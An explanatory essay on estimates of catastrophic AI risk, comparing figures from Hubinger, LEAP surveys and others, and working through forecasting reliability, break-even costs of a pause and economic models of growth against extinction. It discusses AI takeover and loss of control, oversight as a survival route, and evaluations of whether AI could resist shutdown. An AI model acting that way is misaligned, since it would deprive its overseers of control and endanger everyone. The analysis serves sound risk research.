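# What AI Risk Estimates Require of Institutions and Individuals

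## What estimates of catastrophic AI risk say

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, posted on X that the chance of AI wiping out humanity was ">10% within the next decade". Alignment is the work of making AI systems act in accordance with human goals and values. Anthropic is one of a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in protest. Hubinger also wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

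A risk estimate is a stated probability that a defined harm happens within a defined period. Hubinger's sentence meets this definition because it gives a probability that everyone dies within ten years. "P(doom)" is the informal name for someone's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and many p(doom) figures lack a clear harm or a period. What an estimate obliges anyone to do, including Anthropic, depends first on which harm and period it covers.

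### The estimates

Hubinger's figure was fairly ordinary in the field, though it was news to the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed it alongside older figures from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has collected statements by company leaders, including Elon Musk of xAI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, lists a figure for Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026.

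The newest survey figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. In the table, a dash means the source gives no time period for the number.

| Who | Estimate | Event | Period | Date | Source |
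|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | September 2026 | Axios |
| Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | — | 2025 or earlier | Axios |
| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | — | 2025 | Axios |
| Musk | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | — | 2024 | Future of Life Institute |
| Christiano | 46% | not specified | — | 2025 or earlier | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
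| Median LEAP expert, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% / 1% / 2% | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | by 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | May–June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Median LEAP expert, if AI progress is rapid | 1% / 5% / 10% | same | by 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | May–June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Median LEAP expert; median superforecaster | 62%; 70% | AI event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | by 2050 | May–June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |

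Individual opinions vary more widely than this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates of 99.9 percent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 20 percent from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed worries about existential risk in 2024 as "complete B.S.", according to the Future of Life Institute.

For several years the standard reference was a survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research group, first ran in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Their median answer was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because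 a minority gave very high answers. People still quote these results, though they are out of date because AI has changed a great deal since 2023.

Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 percent when researchers asked a Harvard audience a close variant of that question before an event on AI risk. The audience had chosen to attend, and the paper gives that as one likely reason for the difference.

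### Credence and frequency

Hubinger's figure is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 10 percent in an event is as confident of it as of drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten balls. An airline's accident rate is a frequency, the number of accidents divided by the number of flights. Nobody can calculate such a frequency for human extinction, which has never happened and could happen only once.

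Credences can still be good or bad. If a forecaster assigns 10 percent to a large number of claims, about one in ten of them should come true, and a forecaster whose results are far from that deserves less trust. The outcome of the extinction claim can't show whether Hubinger's estimate was good, because nobody would be left to check it after extinction, and survival would also be consistent with his estimate.

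Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison conveys why outsiders were alarmed, but it treats two kinds of probability as the same. A figure for an aircraft usually rests on test data and a fleet's record, while inside an AI lab, the article notes, 10 percent can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". A passenger might refuse to board in either case, but new research could quickly raise or lower an estimate based on ignorance by a large amount. Whether such an estimate is firm enough to act on is contested.

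### Which event, and how bad

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a percentage describes a risk only if the event is specified. In the LEAP answers, the highest probability in the table, 70 percent, is for the mildest event. Fifty deaths would be a serious accident, while a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would mean more than 800 million deaths. A 10 percent chance of such a catastrophe amounts to at least 80 million expected deaths (probability multiplied by deaths), and a 10 percent chance of extinction to about 800 million, not counting future generations who would never be born.

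Some of the events in these estimates include others. Things going "really, really badly" includes human extinction, but also many outcomes that leave most people alive. Amodei has used more than one wording for his estimate. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, quote him at 10 to 25 percent that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That could cover a war or a permanent dictatorship. People tend to repeat such numbers as the chance that everyone dies, but reading his estimate as a 25 percent chance of that misrepresents what he said.

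Takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over people, is a separate outcome from death, and Christiano distinguished the two in September 2026. If developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and then "most people could die". Under that condition, he expected the loss of control but called the deaths only possible, and he gave no probability for either. The 2023 survey question combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, so readers cannot tell how much of the 5 percent applies to each.

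Human extinction within ten years would also meet the LEAP definition of a catastrophe, because more than a tenth of all humans would have to die within some five-year stretch. Anyone who, like Hubinger, gives extinction more than a 10 percent chance must therefore give the LEAP event at least as high a chance. The median LEAP expert, even when assuming rapid progress, gives that event a 1 percent chance by 2030 and 5 percent by 2050. A straight line between those points gives a little above 2 percent by 2036, when Hubinger's decade ends. Although both estimates can be quoted as "10 percent", Hubinger's implies a risk several times higher than the panel's median.

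### By when

The panel's 10 percent runs to 2100 and Hubinger's runs to 2036. To compare estimates over different periods, it helps to convert them into a yearly probability. Call the yearly probability *a* and suppose that it stays constant. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − *a*, and the chance of getting through ten years is (1 − *a*)^10. An estimate of 10 percent over ten years means that this last quantity equals 0.9. Solving for *a* gives

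*a* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105,

or about 1.05 percent a year. (Dividing 10 by ten gives nearly the same answer here. The shortcut gets worse as the probabilities grow: 50 percent over ten years is 6.7 percent a year.)

Applying the same method to the LEAP medians for rapid progress gives roughly 0.2 percent a year between 2030 and 2050, and 0.1 percent a year for the half-century after that. Hubinger's yearly figure is about five times the first rate and ten times the second. Amodei's and Musk's numbers can't be converted to yearly rates because they have no end date.

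Assuming a constant yearly risk simplifies the calculation, but it probably misdescribes Hubinger's view, since he regards current models as low risk. If there were no risk in the first five years of his decade, the risk in each of the remaining five would have to be about 2.1 percent to reach the same total. An annual figure is useful for comparing AI with other hazards, but it's a poor guide to how much time is left.

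### If advanced AI is built

Some estimates assume that very capable AI arrives, and others include the chance that it doesn't. In the 2023 survey, Scher and colleagues report, 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if someone develops AI able to outperform humans at all tasks. Both LEAP rows on catastrophe are conditional too. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert's risk estimate is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. Neither row is an overall forecast, which would require each expert to weight the scenarios by how likely they are.

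Hubinger attached no such condition. His number is best read as an overall probability, which breaks down like this:

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(catastrophe if built) + P(not built) × P(catastrophe if not built).

If someone thinks that superintelligence has a 40 percent chance of arriving within ten years and that extinction by AI is negligible without it, a 10 percent estimate of extinction by AI in that decade implies a 25 percent chance if superintelligence is built. People who expect superintelligence later can agree with that 25 percent and still report a much lower figure for the decade. Many expect it later. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, most LEAP experts think their panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, with a median date of 2050.

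For a company deciding whether to build superintelligence, the relevant figure is the probability of catastrophe if superintelligence is built. The overall figure is lower because it includes the possibility that nobody succeeds in building it, which shouldn't reassure a company that intends to.

Overall estimates also include a guess about how institutions will behave. Some LEAP forecasters doubted that an AI catastrophe would reach a tenth of the population because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. They may be right, but a low estimate that assumes protective rules can't be used to argue that those rules are unnecessary. The Harvard researchers addressed this problem by adding a parenthesis about "unimpeded" AI to their question, which is another reason not to compare their 50.5 percent directly with the older 16.2 percent.

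*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) shows how easily these distinctions are lost. It reports that the typical answer in AI Impacts' 2022 survey was 5 percent for extinction or similarly severe outcomes, and 10 percent when the question mentioned loss of control. It calls the 10 percent figure "close to the one Hubinger cited", but Hubinger's figure is for extinction alone, within ten years.

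### One model and the whole course of development

In September, GDN Online reported that Hubinger had called the risk from existing models "low" in the same period in which he put the chance of human extinction above one in ten. The higher estimate reflected his worry that the technology might soon improve itself to the point of threatening everyone, though he did not explain how the deaths would happen. His earlier essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, described most current language models as "pretty well aligned".

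The two statements are compatible because they cover different risks. One concerns a particular model with known abilities, which its developer can test. The other concerns the whole course of AI development, including models that don't exist yet and models that belong to other companies or to governments. Small risks add up across models. If a hundred models each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would cause it is about 9.5 percent. But Hubinger gives more weight to how AI will change than to this accumulation. He expects later systems to be far more capable than today's, and he knows of no method for aligning them.

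A frontier developer can therefore correctly rate each of its models as low risk while its own staff put the risk of catastrophe from future models at 10% or more. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, notes that Anthropic's August 2026 safety report gave a "low" rating to the risk that highly capable AI causes catastrophic harm by carrying out research and development on its own. The company added that it was less confident of this than before and saw "early signs of potential acceleration". The risks from current and future models become harder to separate when AI does this research, because once a model does a large share of the work on its successors, part of its risk depends on what those successors turn out to be. Tests of the model alone will not reveal that.

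The two estimates also differ in who is responsible for the risk. A single company makes a release decision, whereas many companies and several governments together shape the course of AI development. Each of them can say, with some justification, that the 10 percent risk is not its responsibility.

### From a number to an action

"A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable," Scher and colleagues write, and they point out that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. Many readers will agree on the spot. The word "unacceptable" nevertheless covers a series of separate decisions, and an institution that wants to act on an estimate has to make all of them:

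1. State the estimate in full, with its event, its period, any assumption that advanced AI gets built, and whether it concerns one model or AI development as a whole.
2. Judge whether the estimate is reliable enough to act on, given that it is a credence and that informed people disagree widely.
3. Choose a rule that turns a probability into a duty. The rule might weigh the possible harm against the benefits of AI, or it might limit the risk that one group may impose on others whatever the benefits.
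4. Translate the rule into a threshold that people can observe, such as a model's performance on a test of dangerous abilities, since no instrument measures the probability of extinction.
5. Settle who decides that a model has reached the threshold, and give them the power to stop the work.
6. Settle what happens if the company carries on regardless, which brings in the law and the company's own employees.
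7. Work out whether stopping would lower the risk at all if competitors do not stop.

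## Whether uncertain estimates can justify action

Nobody can check Hubinger's 10 percent estimate against a record of past extinctions. An institution could treat such an estimate as a reason to act, or it could decide that a guess about an unprecedented event doesn't justify spending billions or restricting what other people do.

### The unreliability objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the second view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They examine the ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic and conclude that none works for extinction by AI.

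A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of a reference class, a group of similar drivers. For AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Forecasters can also derive an estimate from theory. This works for asteroids because scientists can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones and use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe, but there is no comparable model of technological progress or politics.

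That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good record wouldn't do much to justify trusting it here. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast. One reports it exactly, while the other never reports less than 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. The first is more accurate, but a judge would need around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95 percent sure of seeing the difference in their scores. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers ten-thousandfold for a lifetime and still appear to have an excellent record.

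Track records also hide the opposite error. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, imagines a world with a 2 percent chance of a large catastrophe each year, so that the catastrophe takes 50 years on average to arrive. Until it does, people who say "roughly zero" have a better record than people who correctly say 2 percent. This is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who would trust superforecasters' low numbers over AI experts' higher ones if they had to choose, partly because of superforecasters' record on other questions.

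The essay objects only to governments using these numbers to justify restricting people's freedom, because a state owes its citizens reasons they can examine. It accepts that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, so it offers little support to a frontier developer that wants to disregard its own staff's estimates.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, raised a different objection in his newsletter Interconnects in September 2026, after Hubinger's post. Lambert considers complete extinction so unlikely that it "isn't worth discussing", but he thinks AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, are worth debating. He worries that the extinction framing will push people to extremes and leave little room for anyone who takes the smaller dangers seriously. He may be right about the politics, but his dismissal of extinction is itself a probability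 estimate about an unprecedented event, and he gives no more of a method for it than Hubinger gave for 10 percent.

### How far forecasters disagree

The best evidence on the disagreement comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. Participants argued for months and had incentives to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median AI expert ended up estimating a 3 percent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38 percent. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter giving 12 percent or more and another quarter giving 0.25 percent or less.

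Neither side changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants were partly looking for confirmation of what they already believed, which is easier when no result will prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

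In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about it, and had them work together for eight weeks. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 percent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

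The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a large fall in population or wellbeing. The sceptics gave 30 percent and the concerned group 40 percent, so much of their disagreement was about timing.

### What a record on AI progress shows

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, and forecasters did poorly on those about AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and domain experts 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcome an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent.

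Over all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute found no correlation between a participant's accuracy on these questions and their view of long-run risk, so these results don't show whether the experts were right about extinction.

Later scoring again shows that forecasters underestimated AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over 18 months superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly".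 He reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of open problems in mathematics, within the year. In September OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

These errors mainly affect the estimated chance that someone builds superintelligence, and have much less bearing on the chance of catastrophe if someone does. Suppose the superforecasters behind the 0.38 percent figure had thought superintelligence 50 percent likely to arrive by 2100. Becoming certain of its arrival would double their estimate to 0.76 percent. For that change alone to raise the estimate to 10 percent, they would have to have started with less than a 4 percent chance of superintelligence this century. Faster progress may also make catastrophe more likely once superintelligence exists, because it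 leaves less time to prepare, but benchmark scores don't show by how much.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that people who forecast AI's abilities accurately can still misjudge its effects on the wider world. Of its 421 forecasters, three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that AI able to do every human job would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Their median predictions for 2025 were close on most benchmarks, but they expected three leading AI companies to have $16 billion in annualised revenue, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion, and overestimated public concern about technology about threefold. Lambert makes the same point about insiders' warnings. He concedes that insiders forecast AI's abilities better than he did and have been right repeatedly, but says their next forecast could still be wrong.

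### Acting without a frequency

A company that releases a model has decided that the risk is low enough, even if nobody wrote down a probability, and a government that doesn't intervene has also made a decision. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay replied that the uncertainty also applies to their own position. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions raise it, and a good policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

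Courts regularly have to make uncertain judgments about one-off events, such as whether a defendant caused a particular injury. In English and American civil courts, the claimant generally wins if the claim is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires much more certainty because punishing an innocent person is a more serious mistake. Judges and juries can decide whether a case meets the relevant standard without calculating an exact probability. Courts also make experts explain their reasoning under cross-examination, and American federal judges can exclude an expert whose method is unreliable, so a p(doom) offered without supporting reasoning would probably not be accepted as evidence.

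Doctors give antibiotics for suspected bacterial meningitis before the laboratory confirms it, because waiting could kill the patient and an unnecessary dose usually does little harm. The blog World Spirit Sock Puppet points out that no patient is exactly average, even for a common disease, so a prognosis always involves some judgment. The same post observes that investors' guesses about bankruptcy affect a company's share price, although a single company can't go bankrupt often enough for anyone to calculate a frequency. A commenter objected that most people who publish a p(doom), unlike traders, don't lose money when they guess badly.

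Engineers break a large unknown into smaller ones. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 divided a nuclear accident into component failures and human errors, estimated each, and combined them according to which failures would have to occur together. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, take inspiration from the study but explain why its method transfers poorly to AI. The method assumes that engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail, but language models work in open-ended settings, and some of their failures hide the fact that something went wrong.

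AI risk estimates have less support than the judgments that courts, doctors and engineers rely on. But institutions and individuals can still ask, as these groups do, how probable something must be before acting on it makes sense.

### The break-even probability

A doctoral researcher, commenting on the newsletter of AI industry critic Gary Marcus, recommended starting an analysis of AI risk with that question. The researcher wrote that people care about p(doom) because it affects how much they would sacrifice to reduce the risk.

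Suppose a precaution costs *C*, the catastrophe would do harm *H*, and the precaution removes a fraction *r* of the risk. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the precaution is worth its cost when *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*. The break-even probability is therefore

*p*\* = *C* / (*r* × *H*).

Take a pause in frontier development that costs $100 billion. This is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning per year as of July 2026, according to Todd. It probably overstates the lost sales, since the companies could go on selling their existing models, but it leaves out whatever benefits the public would have to wait for. For the harm, take the catastrophe in the LEAP survey, which would kill at least 800 million people, and count each death as a loss of $1 million, far less than American regulators use. The harm is then $800 trillion. If the pause removes a tenth of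 the risk, it breaks even at

*p*\* = $100 billion / (0.1 × $800 trillion) = 0.125 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 2 percent, sixteen times the break-even figure. The LEAP median for slow AI progress, 1 percent by 2050, is also well above break-even. People who think the risk is one in a million should reject the pause, because their estimate is below the break-even figure. But the disagreement between 1 percent and Hubinger's 10 percent makes no difference to this decision. One of the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration similarly said that policy should respond to a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying just as it would to a 25 percent chance.

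The result is much more sensitive to *r*. If the pause removes only a hundredth of the risk, the break-even probability rises to 1.25 percent, which is higher than some of the panel's estimates for 2050 and lower than others. If the pause lets less careful competitors take the lead, *r* is negative, and no probability of catastrophe would justify the pause. Debating whether the proposed measure works would often be more useful than debating whether p(doom) is 2 or 10 percent.

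Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this kind of multiplication resembles Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely it is that God exists. When the harm is finite, a small enough probability fails the test, as the one-in-a-million case shows. But their warning is a good one when *H* includes all the people who might ever live, because the break-even point can then fall so low that almost any guess would pass.

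### Survival stories

How much a precaution would help depends on how one expects humanity to survive AI. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways this could happen. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful. If alignment succeeds, powerful AI exists but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. If oversight succeeds, people reliably detect and disable AI systems that would destroy humanity.

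Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The philosophers estimate the chance that the first fails, then the chance that each later one fails given that the earlier ones have, and multiply the four numbers. Someone who gives each story a 50 percent chance of success gets a 6.25 percent chance of doom (0.5⁴). With a 90 percent chance for each, the result is one in ten thousand, and with 10 percent for each it is about 66 percent. These estimates cover a few thousand years, and "doom" here includes near-extinction and a lasting loss of human autonomy, so they aren't comparable with Hubinger's.

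Two people can reach the same total for different reasons. The first row below is an example from the paper, and the second is the same example with two numbers swapped.

| Chance that each story succeeds | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment optimist | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Ban optimist | 10% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 21.6% |

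Suppose each of them could raise the chance of one story by ten percentage points. For the alignment optimist, spending the effort on alignment lowers the total to 17.3 percent, while spending it on a ban lowers it only to 18.9 percent. For the ban optimist the two results are reversed. (Ten points may of course be much cheaper to gain in one place than in the other.)

Their policies could even conflict. Cappelen and his co-authors think that a serious accident is one of the likelier routes to a ban, so preventing every accident could make a ban less likely. People who hope for a ban might prefer making companies liable after an accident to licensing meant to prevent one, while someone relying on oversight would want to prevent all accidents. The philosophers don't conclude that anyone should let a particular accident happen, since preventing it also prevents its harm and may barely affect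 the chance of a ban. Still, an employer who knows only that a researcher's p(doom) is 21.6 percent doesn't know what that researcher thinks the company should do.

The method doesn't make the inputs reliable. If each story's chance of success is between 5 and 25 percent, the total is between about 32 and 81 percent. (The paper gives 24 percent as the lower end, apparently a slip, since 0.75⁴ is about 0.32.) The number of stories also matters, since two more with even odds would cut the 6.25 percent to about 1.6 percent. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, adds that averages mislead when each step is uncertain by orders of magnitude, because a few very high possibilities can dominate them. For a single decision, the average is still the right probability to use, so a person who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 20 percent should act on about 10 percent. But that person has more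 to gain from further research than someone who is sure of 10 percent.

### Robust decisions and the value of information

Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, distinguish between uncertainty due to incomplete knowledge, which research can reduce, and ignorance, where nobody can state even a plausible range. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect place AI risk close to ignorance. Robust decision-making is a method for such cases. Analysts test each option under many combinations of assumptions, look for those in which it does badly, and redesign it if they can. They prefer an option that does acceptably under nearly all the combinations to one that is best under a single forecast.

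This example uses the pause again, alongside a testing programme that costs $1 billion and removes a hundredth of the risk. In the last row, "backfires" means that the pause raises the risk by a tenth. All the figures are illustrative.

| Assumptions | Net benefit of testing | Net benefit of pause |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is 0.01%, pause works | −$0.2 billion | −$92 billion |
| Risk is 2%, pause works | +$159 billion | +$1,500 billion |
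| Risk is 2%, pause backfires | +$159 billion | −$1,700 billion |

Testing never loses much, so it is the more robust choice, though it gives up most of the possible gain. The last row also shows how to improve the pause, since having it take effect only once competitors had joined would remove much of the danger of backfiring.

Value of information measures how much better a decision would be if the decision maker learned something first. Suppose the risk is 2 percent and the pause is equally likely to work or to backfire. The pause then has an expected loss of $100 billion, so a government that knew nothing more wouldn't order it. If the government could first learn whether the pause would work, it would order the pause only if it would, for an expected gain of $750 billion, which is the most it should pay for that information. Learning that the risk is 10 percent instead of 2 would be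 worth nothing here, because the larger gains and losses would cancel, leaving the same expected loss of $100 billion.

To estimate an effect like this, forecasters have to say how the risk would change if someone took a particular action. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses AI models to forecast catastrophic risk every week, including how it changes if AI advances faster or slower than expected. Alexander reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Even a good conditional forecast may not show the action's effect. For example, companies might pause because they had seen something alarming, so the risk would be high in the worlds where they paused.

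Information also has to arrive in time. The participants in the 2023 collaboration looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. One of the best questions was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could operate independently and resist being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. A company that waits for the two camps to agree will probably have to make decisions about several more generations of models before they do.

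## Weighing the chance of catastrophe against the benefits of AI

The break-even calculation for a $100 billion pause left out the benefits AI would have brought in the meantime, which could be large. If AI would make people ten times richer or cure most diseases, refusing to build it would also lead to deaths, and some chance of extinction might be worth accepting. Economists and philosophers have calculated how large a chance, and their answers range from about 2 to 97 percent, mostly because of a few differing assumptions.

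### The highest acceptable risk

Suppose a person consumes an amount *c* each year and gets utility *u*(*c*) from it, where utility is the economist's measure of how good a life is. AI would kill everyone with probability *p*, and otherwise it would multiply consumption by *g*. If death has a utility of zero, the expected utility of building AI is

(1 − *p*) × *u*(*gc*) + *p* × 0.

Without AI the person has *u*(*c*). The gamble is worth taking when the first quantity is larger than the second, which means when

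*p* < 1 − *u*(*c*) / *u*(*gc*).

The comparison therefore depends on how much life improves in proportion to how good it already is. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones measures how good it is now using American estimates that value a life at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, and a year of life is worth roughly six times that. If today's consumption is set to 1, current utility is therefore 6.

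The last input is risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if risk aversion is 1 (logarithmic utility), a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth as much if it is 3. The table applies the formula to a tenfold rise in consumption.

| Risk aversion | Utility function | Utility now | Utility after a tenfold rise | Highest acceptable *p* | Highest acceptable *p* for unlimited consumption |
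|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln *c* | 6 | 8.30 | 28% | just under 100% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/*c* | 6 | 6.90 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) | 6 | 6.495 | 8% | 8% |

The curvature of the utility function matters so much because it determines whether utility has a ceiling. With risk aversion of 2, utility can never pass 7, however rich people become. An average American already has 6, so wealth can add at most one unit, while extinction takes away all six. Under logarithmic utility (risk aversion of 1), which has no ceiling, a hundredfold rise in consumption would justify a 43 percent chance of extinction, and infinite wealth would justify any chance short of certainty. Jones finds that last implication unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes risk aversion above 1.

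Under the formula, the acceptable risk also depends on how much a person already consumes. With risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a risk of up to 26 percent for a tenfold rise, because they have much more to gain, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only 6.5 percent. AI executives are much richer still, so by this reasoning they should be among the most cautious people.

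### Growth against extinction

In Jones's first model, society decides how long to run an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of ending humanity. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption (10 percent growth divided by 1 percent risk). A year of life is now worth six years of consumption, but this value rises as people get richer, so it eventually passes ten and stopping becomes the better choice.

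How soon society should stop the AI depends on risk aversion. With logarithmic utility, it should run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and brings the total chance of extinction to 33 percent. With risk aversion of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk has reached 4 percent. With risk aversion of 3, it should stop after about two and a half years, at a total risk of 2 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should run the AI only while life is worth less than five years of consumption, rather than ten. Life is already worth more than five, so society should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Jones calls both yearly risks "completely made up". To decide whether to run the AI at all, an institution with logarithmic utility would need to know whether the yearly risk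 is 1 or 2 percent, and no forecaster can tell it that.

The second model avoids this by calculating a cutoff for acceptable risk. In this model, humanity faces the risk from AI only once, when it adopts the technology. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or immediately becomes infinite, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The table gives the highest risk that a planner who adds up everyone's discounted utility would accept.

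| Risk aversion | 10% growth, same death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

For infinite consumption and risk aversion of 2, the simple formula gave 14 percent, twice the 7.1 percent here. The figure here is lower because people who turn AI down still get richer at 2 percent a year, so they give up less than a comparison with today's living standards suggests. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024), which extends Jones's work, also found that growth without AI weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

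### Whether AI lengthens life

Halving the death rate raises the acceptable extinction risk far more than making people infinitely rich does. Jones explains that longer life comes "in the same units" as extinction risk. The utility people get from extra consumption has a ceiling, but an extra year of life adds a full year's worth of utility. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and a planner with risk aversion of 2 would accept a 29 percent chance that everyone dies in exchange for that gain.

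Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent, then, should refuse the gamble if AI only brings growth and take it if AI also doubles the human lifespan. For this person, a better forecast of what AI will do for medicine would be more useful than a better estimate of p(doom). That forecast should count only the medical advances that require the dangerous kind of AI. If narrower systems or ordinary research can halve the death rate, people could have that benefit without taking the risk, so it cancels out of the comparison.

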